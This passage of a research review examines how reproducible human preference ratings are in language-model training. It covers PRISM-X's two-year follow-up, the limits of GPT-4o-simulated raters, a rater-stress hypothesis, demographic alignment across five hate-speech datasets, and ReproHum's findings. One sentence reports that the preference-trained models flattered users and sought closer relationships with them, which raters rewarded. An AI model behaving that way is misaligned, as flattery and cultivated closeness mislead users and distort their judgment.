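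People rated both preference-trained models higher than the generic one, by 4.47 to 7.10 points for the personalised model and 3.00 to 5.65 for the pooled one (95% intervals). After full conversations, the personalised model's odds of being ranked first were 1.7 times the generic model's, and the pooled model's were 1.6 times. Pooled feedback accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and adapting to the individual added little.

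Longer responses explain part of the preference-trained models' advantage. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. An extra 49 characters would raise the odds by about 25%, but the observed odds were 31% higher for the pooled model and 46% higher for the personalised one. When the team adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage on all three measures, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Both preference-trained models also flattered users more and sought closer relationships with them, which people rewarded.

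The experiment shows that feedback from 2023 still produced models that the same people liked in 2025, even though the share of them using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. That figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were, because people tend to endorse their own words, and 47% edited the text when invited to.

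PRISM-X doesn't show whether new raters would agree, because all its participants had also contributed to the training data. They also didn't rate their old responses again, so the study can't measure how much individual ratings changed.

The returning group resembled the original sample in gender, education and ethnicity overall, but some small groups nearly disappeared. PRISM had 14 Middle Eastern or Arab participants and PRISM-X had one. Researchers who plan to bring raters back need to recruit enough people from each group at the start to allow for these losses.

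### Simulated raters

Recruiting hundreds of people again is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to simulate the raters. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics and written statements. GPT-4o then ranked the four models, in one version after reading the participant's conversations and in the other after holding its own.

The simulations reproduced the overall result well. The models' estimated overall strengths correlated with the human results at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second, though this comparison covered only four models. But the first version ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the small difference that the experiment was partly designed to detect.

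The simulations did much worse at predicting individuals. As a baseline, the team checked how well each person's ratings matched the ranking they gave in the same trial. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Four models make six pairs, so tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Tau | Same favourite |
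|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulation that read the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulation that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

A tau of 0.22 means the simulation ordered about 61% of pairs the same way the person did, compared with 50% for guessing. The human baseline compares two answers from the same sitting, so people might match their own answers less closely after two years.

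These results are a reason not to use simulations in place of people to replicate a rater effect. A simulation that gave everyone the population's average ranking would reproduce the overall result perfectly but show no difference between groups. If a simulation did show a difference, it might come from how GPT-4o portrays conservatives rather than from their actual tastes. A thousand simulated people would also not be a thousand independent raters, because one model would produce all their answers.

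The simulated conversations were also less varied than the real ones. People raised abortion, immigration to the United Kingdom and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, while the simulated conversations were more often about topics such as remote work and universal basic income. A study of political slant that replaced real conversations with simulated ones would lose some of its most relevant prompts.

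The order of the models on the page also affected the simulations' rankings far more than people's. When the simulations held their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may simulate raters better. Researchers can already use simulations to test their software or find confusing instructions. Before using them to replicate a group difference, researchers should show that the simulations reproduce known differences between real groups.

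### Whether a rater's mood or fatigue matters

If the same raters give different ratings when a study is repeated, their circumstances may have changed rather than their values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress could shift what raters reward. They suggest that people who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

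Their argument starts with a simple formula:

average preference = normal preference + f × δ

Here f is the share of ratings that people give in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the probability of preferring one response. If f is 20% and δ is 0.15, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove the shift. A reward model that fits the 53% preference exactly would score the favoured response about 0.12 points higher than the other. If β is 4 in the earlier formula for the ideal result of training, the odds of producing the favoured response rather than the other rise by about 62%.

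The mathematics shows what would follow if the shift existed, using illustrative numbers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift in preference raters. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

They make five predictions. The most direct is that the preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires companies' records of individual raters. Their planned pilot study would measure emotional style in three checkpoints of Tülu 3 on 200 prompts. This would test whether their measures work, not whether stressed raters caused the style. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels for the new comparisons in Tülu 3's DPO data, so a change in style at the DPO stage couldn't come directly from a tired person.

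Evidence on fatigue from other rating tasks is thin. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that, for three people labelling sentiment, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9 in later batches. The trend was clear for two of them, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. Fatigue could explain the longer runs, but so could a change in the mix of texts. When labels come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels if three labels are equally common, and about 1.8 if one label makes up 60% of the batch and the other two 20% each.

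In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preference ratings of text and audio, people worked faster as they went on but their ratings stayed stable. This is some evidence that fatigue within a session doesn't affect ratings, though it doesn't address months of stressful work.

If a researcher collects all the liberals' ratings first and the conservatives' a month later, the effect of any change in working conditions or the news will look like a political difference. To protect the comparison, she should recruit both groups over the same period, give them the same mixture of prompts in random order and record the time of each rating.

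### The same comparison in five datasets

Comparing datasets that different teams collected can show whether a demographic finding holds for new raters and new texts. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compares five datasets of offensive or hateful language, containing 219,359 ratings, to find which groups' labels GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash matched most closely. It measures a finished model's agreement with each group, not the effect of training on that group's feedback.

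Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about which raters language models match best. In the POPQUORN dataset, one study found the best match with White and female raters, while another found no match with women. A third study, using different data, found the closest match with Asian Americans.

Alipour and colleagues averaged each group's labels for each text and correlated these averages with the models' labels. They then tested whether the correlations differed, instead of comparing which ones were significant. Both models matched women better in four datasets and men better in the fifth. In POPQUORN, the direction depended on the sample of ratings. The models matched Hispanic raters slightly better than White raters in one dataset and worse in two others.

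Only one difference had the same direction in all five datasets. The table shows it for GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Correlation with Black raters | Correlation with White raters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

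Sample size may explain some of this gap. In four of the datasets, Black raters make up 4% to 13% of the sample and White raters 62% to 83%, so the average Black rating of a text often comes from fewer labels and is noisier. If a model's labels had a correlation of 0.8 with each group's true average opinion, and individual labels had an intraclass correlation of 0.4 within texts, then four White labels and one Black label per text would give observed correlations of 0.68 and 0.51. But the models also matched individual labels from White raters more often than those from Black raters, and that comparison doesn't depend on how many labels go into an average.

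Alipour and colleagues then tried to explain when a model gives exactly the same label as a rater. Gender and ethnicity explained almost nothing, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of variation explained) of 0.015. That figure rose to 0.213 when they added how difficult the text was, how sensitive the rater was to offensive language and how closely the rater agreed with others in the same group.

This increase is less informative than it looks, because the team calculated both sensitivity and agreement from the label that the model has to match. It measured sensitivity by ranking a rater's label among all the labels for that text, and agreement by the label's distance from the group's average. Someone who gives an unusual label will probably differ from both the group and the model, so these measures partly duplicate the outcome. The evidence that demographic findings change from one dataset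 to another is much stronger than the evidence about why they change.

Maurer and colleagues later found no clear effect of any single rater trait in POPQUORN or the hate-speech corpus, which is consistent with Alipour and colleagues' finding. But both datasets are among the five Alipour and colleagues analyzed, so this is a new analysis of the same raters rather than a replication with new ones.

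### ReproHum and the missing records

The ReproHum project set out to repeat human evaluations of language systems in several laboratories, and first found that few of them were repeatable. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, examined 116 suitable papers published between 2018 and 2022. Fewer than 5% gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation, and 59 left the number of participants unclear.

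The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers and received replies for 39%. It obtained enough material to continue with only 20 papers. Material was often missing because the person who ran the experiment had moved on and nobody had kept the files. The team selected six experiments and found flaws, errors or bugs in five. It therefore abandoned its plan to compare repeats with the originals and decided to standardise and correct existing experiments, then run each one twice.

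In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) bring together results for 26 evaluations from the project and related work. They use a coefficient of variation to measure how much scores vary between studies. This is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. By those limits, 8 evaluations had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor.

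New raters can give different scores but support the same conclusion. In one evaluation of questions about children's stories, new raters scored all three sources of questions 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, but ranked the sources in the same order. Similarly, in a study of rater effects, new liberal and conservative raters could both be stricter than the original ones, while the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

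Other repeats changed the ranking of systems. In a study of rewritten sentences, the system with the highest original score came last in the repeat, and only 6 of 15 pairs of systems kept their order. Two laboratories repeated a comparison of two summarisation systems and reached opposite conclusions. The systems' average ranks differed by 0.19 in the original study, by 0.06 in one repeat, and by 0.03 in the opposite direction in the other. Such small differences might well be compatible, but judging that requires standard errors as well as averages.

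Evaluations with more raters tended to be more reproducible. Belz and colleagues identify 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, and 13 of these had a coefficient below 23. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the number of raters may not be the only reason.

When repeats disagreed, the team had several language models do the evaluation and checked which result the models' ratings matched. That may help when raters are looking for factual errors, but it would be a poor way to settle a disagreement between groups of raters, because the group whose tastes differ most from the models' ratings would look mistaken. Alipour and colleagues' results suggest that this could disadvantage Black raters.

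ReproHum's experience matters for preference data because each kind of repetition depends on particular records:

- Without rater identifiers, a researcher can't calculate the intraclass correlation, correct for repeated ratings, divide the raters into random halves or compare a person's earlier and later answers.
- Without timestamps, she can't check for fatigue or see whether one group rated under different conditions.
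- Without the original instructions, screening rules and wording of the demographic questions, she can't recruit comparable people or tell whether a failed repeat reflects a different procedure.
- Without the exact responses that people saw, she can't give new raters the same items.

Kirk and colleagues could run PRISM-X because they could match returning participants to their earlier ratings. Identifiers create a privacy risk, especially when combined with detailed demographics. A random code for each person is enough for most reanalyses. The original team can keep the link between codes and recruitment accounts private and send later invitations itself.
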